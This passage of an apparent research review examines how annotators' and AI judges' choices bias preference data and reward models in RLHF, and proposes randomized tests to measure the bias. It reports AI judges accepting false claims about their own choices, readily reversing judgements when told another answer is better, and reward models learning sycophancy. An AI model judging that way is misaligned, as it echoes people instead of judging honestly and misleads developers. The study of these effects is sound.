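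Sunk costs may distort Ana's behaviour more than the ratings she gives. After twenty prompts, she may be reluctant to start again and keep code she would have thrown away after one. Cursor checks whether edits stay in the codebase, so it would count that code in the model's favour.

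## What annotation studies show about judgements after a choice

Paid annotators seldom act on the answers they compare, but many developers ask them to choose an answer and then rate how much better it is, explain the choice, or continue the conversation from it. If choosing alone changes a judgement, the change could show up in these later steps.

### Choosing first and judging afterwards

Anthropic described an early version of this work in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A crowdworker wrote a message to the model, saw two replies and picked one to continue from. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so after the first she was judging replies that followed from one she had chosen. This probably matters less than it seems, because both new replies continue from the same earlier one, and both would benefit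 if she had grown fonder of it.

Crowdworkers also marked how strongly they preferred the answer they picked. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so an exaggerated preference could affect training only by keeping a near-tie that would otherwise have been dropped.

Meta gave the strength of a preference more influence. *Llama 2* (2023) describes annotators who had to choose one of two replies and also say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. In training, a stronger label required a wider gap between the two replies' scores. The nurse's two answers had scores of 1.0 and 0.4, which gave a penalty of about 0.44. If the label required an extra gap of 1 (an invented figure), the penalty would rise to about 0.91, and training would push the scores further apart. Annotators who exaggerate their preference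 after choosing would therefore train the reward model to exaggerate small differences.

The strength labels were not arbitrary, however. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored the chosen reply higher 81% of the time when annotators had called it significantly better, and 55% of the time when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. If annotators had made up the strength of their preference after choosing, the two figures should have been about equal. Annotators could still all have exaggerated by one step on the scale.

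According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its next generation of models only on pairs in which annotators rated their choice better or significantly better. A one-step difference in the rating could therefore decide whether a pair was used. Annotators also edited the preferred reply to improve it, but they did this after rating it, so the editing could not have affected the rating.

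For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and scored replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software kept the highest-scoring model for the rest of the conversation. Afterwards, participants rated how well that model had performed on qualities such as good writing, and how much each quality had mattered in their choice. These two sets of ratings were closely related, but both were only weakly related to what participants had earlier said they wanted from AI models in general.

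This pattern would appear if people built their reasons from whatever the chosen model did well. It would also appear if people chose a reply for its writing and truthfully said so, since what people say they want in general may not predict what matters to them in a particular conversation. When models tied for first place, the software picked one at random. This could have allowed a fair test of whether people come to like the model they continue with, but participants never rated the model that wasn't picked again.

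In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these participants. Each person picked a favourite from four opening replies, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and scored them. Because everyone picked a favourite first, the experiment cannot show what the final scores would have been without that choice.

Some newer projects collect the choice and its strength in a single mark, so the choice cannot influence a separate, later rating. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair this way and justified their judgement in one or two sentences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a similar five-point scale with optional notes.

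Much less is known about how the largest companies now collect their data. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that as of 2026 no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that researchers have hardly studied how small changes to an interface affect the people using it.

### Fifty annotators and 200 swapped replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the card trick from the face experiments to AI annotation. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 data and picked the better reply in each. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed the participant one reply on a new page, said it was the one they had selected, and asked for a reason. On four of the ten pages, it was the reply they had just rejected.

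Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. Wu then used language models to identify which reply each written reason described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the reply they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the reply they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
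| Praise too vague to match either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a reply that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate, citing its claim about brightness.

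In those 42 cases, the reason people gave cannot have been their reason for choosing, because it described the other reply. People can evidently write a plausible explanation without knowing what led them to choose. Developers should therefore be cautious about treating written justifications as a record of why annotators preferred a reply. The justifications still have some value, since more of the specific reasons in Wu's study fitted the reply people had actually chosen than the one they had rejected.

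The experiment does not show that choosing a reply raises its rating, because participants never rated the replies or chose between the same pairs again. Johansson and colleagues did ask people who had judged faces to choose again, and found that swapping had changed many of their choices. Wu argues that the same thing happens in annotation, which is plausible but untested.

The experiment does not show that training labels change either. A developer would store the participant's original click, made before the swap, and real annotation platforms do not swap replies. Annotators who miss a swap, or notice it and keep quiet, would corrupt the training signal only if the platform let their explanation overwrite the click, though Wu writes that both groups corrupt it equally. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but that experiment cannot show how often annotators would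 reverse their own.

### How many swaps people really missed

Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that passed without an objection. The interval assumes that the 200 trials were independent, but they came from only 50 people, and someone who objects once is probably more likely to object again. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, but it is unlikely to change the conclusion that most swaps drew no objection.

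People may notice a swap without objecting to it. By Wu's count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them had not objected to any swap at the time but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Some may have worked it out only when asked. Others may have assumed the website had made a mistake and carried on because they were there to finish a paid task.

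Wu also cites a 2025 experiment by Grassi and colleagues, in which pupil measurements suggested that some people who don't report the swap have still registered it. This conflicts with the earlier finding by Johansson's group that people's pupils did not widen when they missed a swap. If Grassi's group is right, some of the 69 written reasons that fitted the original choice may have come from people who half noticed the swap.

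Low engagement is another possible explanation. Participants agreed with the existing labels on 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. In Anthropic's check, its researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, so the pairs were hard to judge even for people who cared about the result. Wu's rules also allowed pairs that shared most of their wording. Someone who skimmed two similar replies and clicked on one would have little to remember, and missing the swap would reflect the task more than their self-knowledge.

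Wu found that when participants missed a swap, their explanations were as long as those for their real choices and took as long to write. That makes it less likely that people rushed only the swapped trials, but they could have rushed all of them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) suggests that reading habits are related to agreement between annotators. Annotators who reread replies agreed with one another more often, while those who kept switching between two replies disagreed more often. Wu's explanation page showed only one reply, so participants could not go back and compare the two.

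### Unstable preferences and the order of questions

Annotators also contradict themselves when nobody swaps anything. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in the PRISM data where someone scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference to report. They picked these cases because the scores differed, so the cases do not show how often this happens.

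Inattention could explain many such contradictions, though Ghafouri and colleagues say they also occurred among annotators who passed attention checks. Either way, choice blindness is less meaningful when annotators hardly had a preference in the first place.

In the memory study, ten annotators repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply again 74% of the time when they had called it much better, and in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when they had called it slightly better. If choosing a reply made annotators like it much more for days afterwards, they should have repeated even close choices fairly reliably. With so few cases, however, the true figure for slight preferences could plausibly be from about 41% to 74%.

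Unstable scores also make rationalization harder to detect, because they allow a larger selection effect of the kind Chen and Risen found with art prints.

Researchers could test whether choosing an answer changes later judgements by randomly assigning annotators to choose, score or explain first. No published annotation experiment appears to have done this. The closest evidence shows that judgements depend on how and when researchers ask for them, but this may have nothing to do with commitment to an earlier choice.

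*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scoring replies separately and ranking them directly can give contradictory preferences in 60% of the data. Ties probably account for much of this, because people's scores tied in 41% of cases and their rankings in 31%. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which the order of two questions affected how often people labelled posts as hate speech and as offensive language. Neither question asked people to defend a choice, so an order effect alone is not evidence of rationalization.

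Prompting people before they make a judgement can also change their explanation without making them less sure of it. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers prompted some annotators to draw on personal experience, which changed the reasons they gave for their reading of a text. These annotators committed to a single reading in 71% of their explanations, compared with 64% in the control group. The researchers concluded that annotators had reached different readings with about the same commitment. An explanation can therefore sound equally firm whichever considerations the annotator had in mind.

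### Replacing annotators with AI judges

Many teams avoid the cost of human annotation by having a language model compare the replies. The model can also treat a reply differently after choosing it, even though it has no personal stake in the choice and does not get bored.

Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies. Each model picked a reply and explained why. Wu then told it that it had picked the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

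The models could catch the error by looking back at their own explanations, which were still in the conversation, so Wu repeated the test with models that had named their choice without giving a reason. Four of the fifteen now accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 changed most, from 1.5% to 52%, and the paper's headline claim that blindness rose to over 50% comes from this result. Six models still caught nearly every error without an explanation to look back at.

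In another test, Wu correctly repeated the model's choice but told it that the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid results, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since many of the pairs were close. But changing a choice so readily is nearly the opposite of post-decision rationalization, and an AI judge that does so is more likely to repeat the developer's opinion than to defend its own. None of the fifteen models is among today's strongest, so newer judges may do better on both tests.

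Models' judgements also depend on how they are requested. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that models often gave different answers when researchers asked about several criteria together rather than separately. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most conversational models made more rational decisions about risk, by an economist's standard, when asked for a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a longer mathematical explanation often gave worse results than asking for the short one. Asking an AI judge to justify its decision can therefore change that decision.

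### Choice-supportive bias in language models

In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for choice-supportive bias. For 17 of them, they adapted Henkel and Mather's memory experiment. A model chose between two options in each of five pairs, then had to match features to options. The descriptions were still in the conversation, so the model could have looked up every answer. Even so, most models were more accurate about the good features of the options they had chosen than about the good features of the options they had rejected.

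GPT models tended to attribute bad features as well as good ones to the options they had chosen, so not all the errors favored the choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family.

In the second experiment, which did not depend on memory, one AI agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features. A second agent learned of the decision and commented on the neutral features. GPT-4o scored how favourable the comments were, from −5 to 5. Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral features favourably or neutrally, and all models described the rejected candidate's unfavourably. The researchers also gave the task to 284 university-educated people, who averaged 2.11 for the candidate they chose and −2.17 for the other. Many models had a smaller gap between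 the two scores.

This result has the same selection problem as Brehm's experiment. The first agent saw the neutral features before choosing, so it may have picked the candidate whose neutral features it found more appealing. If the second agent shared that taste, its comments would favour the chosen candidate even if it ignored the decision. A cleaner test would keep both candidates the same and randomly vary which one the second agent was told had been chosen.

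The second agent had no decision of its own to defend. Changing the prompt from "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" widened the gap between the two candidates from 3.9 points to 5.8. Zhuang and colleagues took this as a sign that a sense of control strengthens the bias. But they tested the gap under each wording separately and reported no test of the increase. The chosen candidate's average under the first wording had a standard error of 2.09, so the 1.9-point increase could easily be due to chance.

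A model has no purchase to defend, so "bias" can only mean that it judges the same option differently because the conversation labels it as chosen. This does not require any discomfort. Zhuang's team suggests that models learned this pattern from human writing, in which people often praise what they picked. A model might also treat a request to comment on the winner as a request to explain why it won, or continue in the approving tone of its earlier answer.

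This kind of bias should matter little when an AI judge compares two replies once, because it has no earlier choice to support. It could matter when a model chooses between replies and then scores them in the same conversation, or when an agent reviews its own plan. Unlike a person, a model can start again with no record of what it chose.

Removing the bias would not make the judge a good substitute for the user. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o read each participant's conversations, then play that participant and rank the four models. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

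Retraining can reduce choice-supportive bias in language models. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, trained four models on 2,500 artificial examples. Most had the model assess the chosen and rejected options on the same features, while the rest taught it to rely on the stated facts. On average, the bias fell by 82% in the memory task and 94% in the task with neutral features. Asking models to reason step by step, without retraining, reduced the bias by 88% in the neutral-features task but made one of the four models much worse in the memory task.

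Reducing the bias did not always improve judgement. Before retraining, GPT-4o-mini correctly placed 66% of the good features of chosen options and 34% of those of rejected ones. Afterwards the figures were 47% and 53%. The average stayed at 50%, so the model made about as many mistakes as before but spread them more evenly. The retraining examples also encouraged models to classify features as good, bad or neutral, which is close to what the second task measured. The researchers tested the method on lists of features, so it may not make a model fairer when it compares two long answers to a question like the nurse's.

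## What biased ratings do to a reward model

A reward model's input is only the conversation and the answer, which usually don't show whether the user had acted on the answer before rating it. If acting on an answer raises its rating, training will link the increase to something in the text.

### A bonus for acted-on answers

Suppose the nurse gets answers A and B, acts on one of them, and compares the two a few weeks later. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the scores the answers deserve, and let $b$ be the bonus an answer gains because she acted on it. Let $a_A$ be 1 if she acted on A and 0 if she did not, and likewise for $a_B$. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

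$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + b(a_A - a_B)]}}$$

If the user acted on both answers or on neither, $a_A - a_B$ is zero and $b$ disappears. If she acted on only one, $b$ shifts the comparison towards that answer.

If many users compare answers like these, and half act on A while half act on B, the bonus helps each answer equally often, so two equally good answers still win half the time each. If A is better by 0.3, it still wins more often, but its lead shrinks a little. With $b = 1$, A wins 55.9% of comparisons instead of 57.4%, and its fitted lead is 0.24.

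Researchers rely on the same cancellation to handle judges who favour an answer because of its position. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) adds one shared term for position bias, which cancels under a balanced design. When the researchers let the bias vary between the features they were scoring, the typical score moved by only 1% of the spread. A developer can balance positions by shuffling the order of the answers, but has no such control over which answer people act on.

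Suppose a directive answer tells the user to accept the job, while a cautious answer suggests asking for a week to think. Assume the cautious answer is truly better by 0.3, that $b = 1$, and that users act on the directive answer in 80% of pairs and on the cautious one in 20%.

| Answer the user acted on | Share of pairs | Directive answer's lead | Directive answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 80% | −0.3 + 1 = 0.7 | 66.8% |
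| Cautious | 20% | −0.3 − 1 = −1.3 | 21.4% |
| Either | 100% | | 57.7% |

The bonus raises the directive answer's win rate from 42.6% to 57.7%, so the fitted reward model scores it about 0.31 higher than the cautious answer, which reverses the true order. The model learns to reward whatever sets directive answers apart, such as a confident tone, direct instructions or a lack of caveats. It will then reward those features in answers to other questions, including answers that nobody would act on.

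These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured $b$ for AI answers. A value of 1 is large, since it means an acted-on answer beats an equally good one 73% of the time. But with the same 80–20 split, any bonus $b$ above about 0.49 is enough to reverse the order. With $b = 1$, the order reverses once users act on the directive answer in more than 63% of pairs.

The bonus does less harm when people act on the better answer. If users acted on the cautious answer in 80% of pairs, the reward model would score it 0.82 higher, which overstates its lead but still ranks the two answers correctly. Since people mostly act on answers they think are good, much of the bias may take this milder form. The bias is most harmful when people act on advice for reasons other than its quality.

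### Why more ratings do not help

With 100 comparisons, the directive answer could easily win 48% to 67% of them by chance. With 10,000, its share will probably fall within one percentage point of 57.7%. More data makes the developer more certain of a figure that is wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result about raters who favour answers that agree with the user. They assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, so neither small samples nor a weak model can be to blame. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the raters' log-odds do. (Log-odds are the score differences that the formula would need to produce the observed win rates.)

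Because the condition depends on average log-odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If an agreeable answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, and only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average slightly favours correcting the user. Similarly, a few directive answers that nearly everyone recognises as disastrous could offset a small bonus on many others.

A reward model can learn to prefer agreement only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Likewise, it can learn to prefer commitment only from pairs with one directive and one cautious answer. Nie and colleagues at Meta already discard pairs that differ too much in length or number of emoji, so that their preference model does not learn to reward length or emoji. Discarding pairs that differ in directness would remove the bias against cautious answers, but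 it would also remove any evidence that users are better off with direct ones.

There is some evidence that such biases reach real reward models. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the raters share the misconceptions in those prompts. Chat users nearly always rate answers to their own prompts, so any effect of commitment would add to any effect of shared misconceptions.

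Developers cannot detect the bias from the comparisons alone, because unbiased users would also choose the directive answer 57.7% of the time if it really were better by 0.31.

Watching what users do next may not settle the matter either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from how well each one works. Suppose one kind of advice works half the time, but she counts 40% of its failures as successes, so it seems to her to work 70% of the time. If she misjudges every option by the same rule, her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really work as often as hers seem to. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which user is biased, however long he watches.

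This proof covers only a fixed bias. If users dismiss failures more readily as they grow more confident, it is an open question whether their choices alone would reveal the bias. Biechy and colleagues show that such users have some chance of sticking with a worse option forever, so experience would not always correct their opinions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* why some errors average out and others do not. They hypothesize that distressing work might change what annotators prefer, but have not yet tested this. If the effect varies randomly between annotators and averages zero, more labels will dilute it. If it usually shifts preferences in the same direction, it remains even when every annotator works independently. Inflated ratings for answers that users acted on behave like the second kind of error whenever users act on one sort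 of answer more often than others.

Training the assistant can then enlarge the error. In the idealised version of RLHF that both papers use, a change of $\Delta r$ in the gap between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by

$$e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the example, the bonus moves the directive answer from 0.3 behind to 0.31 ahead, so $\Delta r$ is 0.61. Suppose the starting model writes the two answers equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.25. With accurate scores, the trained assistant would choose the directive answer 23% of the time. With the biased scores, it would choose it 78% of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, so these percentages show the direction of the effect better than its size.

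### Thumbs have no second answer

A thumbs-up model predicts whether a user will approve of a single answer. With the same bonus, the probability is

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r + ba)}}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if she acted on the answer and 0 if she did not. In a comparison, the two answers share the same user, question and moment, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. A thumbs rating has no second answer to subtract, so $b$ remains whenever she acted.

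Suppose users act on 80% of cover letters and 20% of history explanations, and the answers are equally good. If half of the answers would get a thumbs-up without being acted on, a bonus of 1 raises the thumbs-up rate to 68% for cover letters and 55% for history explanations.

A reward model that takes the question as input can in principle learn that cover letters get more approval whatever the answer says. But a live product usually shows only one answer to each question, so the model must estimate from other people's conversations how much of the approval came from the question, the user or the answer. If assistants tend to write more confidently when asked for something the user will send, the model may attribute the extra approval to the confident writing.

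Nie and colleagues trained two classifiers that work on single answers in this way. One predicts whether the user gives a thumbs-up, and the other predicts whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. Meta's main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. This limits the damage because annotators seldom act on what they read.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Wu, whose human experiment swapped the answers people had chosen, also tested how the share of wrong labels affects a reward model. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data and reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels before training two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu then tested both on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

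Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a change that a developer would probably overlook. Even reversing 30% lowered it by only 4.5 points. The reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the other, was more sensitive. DeBERTa's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's halved at about 33%.

Accuracy also understated how much the model's rankings changed. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels reversed ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a version trained on the original labels. Some of the new rankings were right and others were wrong, so their effects on accuracy largely cancelled out.

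Production reward models are usually much larger than these and may tolerate more random error. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were wrong, so the reversals added to existing errors.

This robustness doesn't extend to biased ratings, because it depends on the reversals being random, which weakens a preference without overturning it. If the cautious answer should win 57.4% of comparisons, reversing 10% of labels at random leaves it winning 56%, and it stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. In the worked example, the bonus changes about 24% of the labels, mostly in favour of the directive answer, and puts that answer ahead by 0.31. Reversing the same share of labels at random would leave the cautious answer ahead by 0.16.

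Wu found the same loss of confidence. As random errors increased, the share of test pairs the model got right with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero, but confident mistakes did not become more common. A consistent bias, by contrast, should produce confident mistakes, and a larger model might learn that bias more accurately.

Ordinary accuracy tests could even favor a biased reward model. Wu tested the models against unaltered labels, but a developer usually tests on held-out ratings from the same users, which contain the same bonus. In the example, a reward model that always chose the directive answer would agree with 57.7% of the test labels, while one that correctly chose the cautious answer would agree with 42.3%. The developer would therefore pick the wrong model.

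The effect also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 23% of test pairs. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of test pairs.

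A bonus for acted-on answers would also change the labels on close pairs, because it can reverse only preferences weaker than itself. A user who strongly prefers the cautious answer will still choose it after acting on the other. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and commitment would reverse only some of them, so we can't infer from the experiment how much damage to expect.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose answers. A language model wrote 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts, a damaged model chose the one it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and the undamaged model scored that choice. With half the labels reversed, the choices were no better than random. Yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more candidates to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

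### A test of Anthropic's preference model

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave more thumbs-up ratings in conversations that might distort their beliefs or take over their decisions. If user approval carried over directly into reward models, one trained by Anthropic should favour these conversations too. The researchers tested this and found no clear effect.

The researchers used a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to prompt a disempowering reply, such as a flat verdict on a moral question that the user should settle for herself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The preference model chose the best reply from larger and larger sets of these, and Opus judged whether the chosen reply was disempowering.

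When the standard preference model chose from more replies, the share of its choices that were disempowering neither clearly rose nor clearly fell. It behaved unlike either of the two preference models the researchers simulated for comparison, one that always avoided disempowering replies and one that always chose them.

This is evidence that a reward model doesn't automatically give high rewards to whatever users give a thumbs-up. Annotators' comparisons, written guidelines and other training data may dilute or correct the influence of what users like. But we can't infer much from the test about a reward model trained mainly on ratings of acted-on answers, because the standard model was trained for broader aims. The test also used replies to invented conversations, in which no user had acted on anything.

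The flat average has other possible explanations. The grader sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason, and this noise could have hidden a modest effect. Opposite effects on different questions could also have cancelled out. When Shapira and colleagues separated questions by whether a reward model favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on one set and less common on the other. An average over all the questions would have hidden much of this difference.

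### When adoption counts as satisfaction

Most users never rate an answer, so developers also try to infer satisfaction from behaviour. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for AI overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu built the system.

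They collected 6,589 searches from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, each with the user's rating of the overview from 1 to 5. Their system reads the search, the overview and a record of what the user did, including how long the overview was on screen, which results she opened and what she searched for next. It labels each action as a sign of satisfaction, a sign of dissatisfaction or neither, then predicts her rating. Training rewards it for predicting ratings accurately and for matching another model's labels on the most influential actions.

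The predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings, compared with at most 0.41 for the other methods tested, but were still off by more than a point on average. Behaviour added information, since removing it from a version without this training reduced the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35.

One of the researchers' cases shows how adoption can be mistaken for satisfaction. A user searched for a conference poster layout, had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. The system treated the second search as evidence that she had adopted the recommended layout, and counted this in the overview's favour. It also treated the long viewing time as a sign that the overview was too wordy.

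The user complained that the overview was too wordy. The questionnaire offered that complaint only to people who gave a rating of 3 or below, so she had apparently used the advice without being satisfied with it. Nobody checked whether she made a two-column poster, and she may have searched for the layout to see whether it was any good.

Adoption is still useful evidence, because people tend to adopt answers they think are good. But if the ratings used for training already include a bonus for adoption, the system would correctly learn that people who adopt an answer rate it higher, and would predict higher ratings for other users who adopt answers but never rate them. Wang and colleagues propose using predicted satisfaction directly as a reward for training AI overviews. That would extend the bonus from the small group of users who leave ratings to everyone whose behaviour the search engine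 records.

A developer who also rewards adoption may count the same commitment twice. Suppose that half of all answers are good, and that users adopt good answers twice as often as bad ones and also give them a thumbs-up twice as often. If the two signals were independent, an answer with both would have an 80% chance of being good. But if users gave the thumbs-up only because they had adopted the answer, the thumbs-up would add no information, and the chance would be 67%. Cursor, which uses both surviving edits and users' follow-up messages, could have this problem if programmers complain less about code they have already built on.

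The bonus may be small in Wang and colleagues' data because the questionnaire appeared beneath the overview, so many people probably answered it before acting much on the advice. The bonus would matter more for an assistant that drafts a resignation letter and asks for a rating after learning that the user has sent it.

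## Ways to collect feedback that measure or avoid the bias

Nobody appears to have measured how much acting on an AI answer raises its rating. A company that runs a chat assistant could do so fairly easily, because it already decides when to ask for ratings and could randomize the timing.

### Randomizing when users rate

The developer randomly splits users who have received an answer into two halves. The developer asks the first half to rate the answer right after reading it, before they can act on it, and the second half after they have had time to act but before they can know the results. The nurse would be asked on either Monday evening or Wednesday night. Each user rates the answer once, and the developer asks everyone in the second half, including people who did nothing with the answer.

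In the invented example that illustrated selection, half of users act, and acting adds exactly 0.3 to their rating. The test would produce these averages:

| When users rate | Users who act | Users who do not act | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |
| After time to act | 0.86 | −0.56 | 0.15 |

The averages for all users differ by 0.15. Only half of the users acted, so the developer divides by 0.5 and recovers the true effect of 0.3. Selection does not distort this result, because users' opinions of the answer did not affect when they rated it.

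The test requires both halves to respond at the same rate. Suppose everyone answers the early request, but users who did not act are half as likely to answer the late one as users who acted. The late average then rises to 0.39 and the estimate to 0.78, more than twice the true effect.

It also assumes that ratings stay the same among users who do not act. A nurse who turned the job down might defend that decision by thinking less of the advice. If rejecting the advice lowered ratings by 0.3, the drop would cancel the rise among users who acted, and the two halves would have the same average rating even though everyone had rationalized. The developer can check for this by recording what users in the early half later did, then comparing the two halves separately for users who acted and users who did not.

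That check works only if asking early doesn't change who acts. Being asked for a rating might prompt the nurse to reread the answer, notice how little it says about rosters, and stay in her old job. Comparing overall averages is safer, provided the developer divides by the share who acted in the late half.

The late request must also reach users before they learn how their decision turned out. Code runs or crashes at once, so the test suits decisions about job offers and large purchases better than programming. A five-star scale is also a problem if most users give five stars straight away, because their ratings cannot rise.

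If acting on an answer raises ratings by 0.40 standard deviations (the corrected estimate for choosing) and half of users act, the developer needs about 400 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With the lower estimate of 0.26 from *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, he needs about 930. If only one user in ten acts, these numbers rise to roughly 9,800 and 23,000. The effect of acting on a single answer could be smaller than either estimate, but a popular assistant could still collect enough ratings in a day.

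The same review encourages researchers to simulate a new design before using it. Here, the developer would simulate ratings that are not affected by acting on an answer and check that the test finds an effect of about zero.

### Randomly encouraging users to act

A second test is to encourage a random subset of users to act. Suppose a reminder raises the share of users who act from 40% to 60%. If acting adds 0.3 to a rating, the reminder should raise the average rating by 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by the 20-point increase in acting (0.20) gives the effect of acting, 0.3.

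In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) used this method on decisions as big as the nurse's. He set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin, and collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job. Two months later, the choices people reported on important decisions matched the coin 56% of the time. A toss in favor of a change therefore raised the chance of making it by about 12 percentage points.

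In the published version, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021), people assigned by a coin toss to make an important change were happier six months later and more satisfied with their decisions. By then many of them had lived with the results, and the change may simply have been a good idea, so this is not evidence of rationalization. To isolate the effect of commitment, a developer would have to ask users within days of the decision, and ask about the advice instead of happiness.

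If the encouragement were as weak as Levitt's coin, detecting an effect of 0.40 standard deviations would take about 6,600 users in each half. The encouragement must also affect ratings only by changing what people do. A message that praises the draft could raise its rating directly, whereas a more prominent "send" button probably would not. The result applies only to people whose decisions the encouragement changed, and they may have had weaker opinions of the answer to begin with.

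Levitt's participants chose to take advice from a coin toss. But a company should not push unsuspecting users to resign to study their ratings, so this test is appropriate only for small decisions, such as whether to send a routine email now or later. The timing test suits the nurse better because it does not influence her decision.

### Finding a rater with nothing to defend

To avoid the bias rather than measure it, developers could train only on ratings that users give before acting. On Monday evening, for example, the nurse has not yet resigned and so has no resignation to justify. This requires little beyond an extra interruption, but it favours answers that merely sound good. Early approval can also fade even when users have made no decision they could regret. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people felt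 2.5 percentage points more positive after talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and participants' psychosocial health did not improve.

Warning users about flattery may not fix early ratings. In the donation study by Maier and colleagues, participants judged ChatGPT more sycophantic than human advisers but still found it more trustworthy and convincing.

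Alternatively, the developer can let the user act on an answer and later ask her to rate it alongside two or three others, in random order and without labels showing which one she used. This should help if the bonus depends on knowing which answer she chose, as the experiments with blind choices and swapped faces suggest. Wu's annotators raised no objection to most swapped replies moments after choosing, so many users might not recognise a routine answer weeks later.

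In blind rating, users compare answers without being told which one they originally received. A nurse who took a job on an AI's advice would still recognise the answer that told her to take it, and she might prefer any answer that agrees with what she did. Blind rating works better for answers that serve the same purpose, such as three cover letters for one vacancy, though a user may remember a letter she edited.

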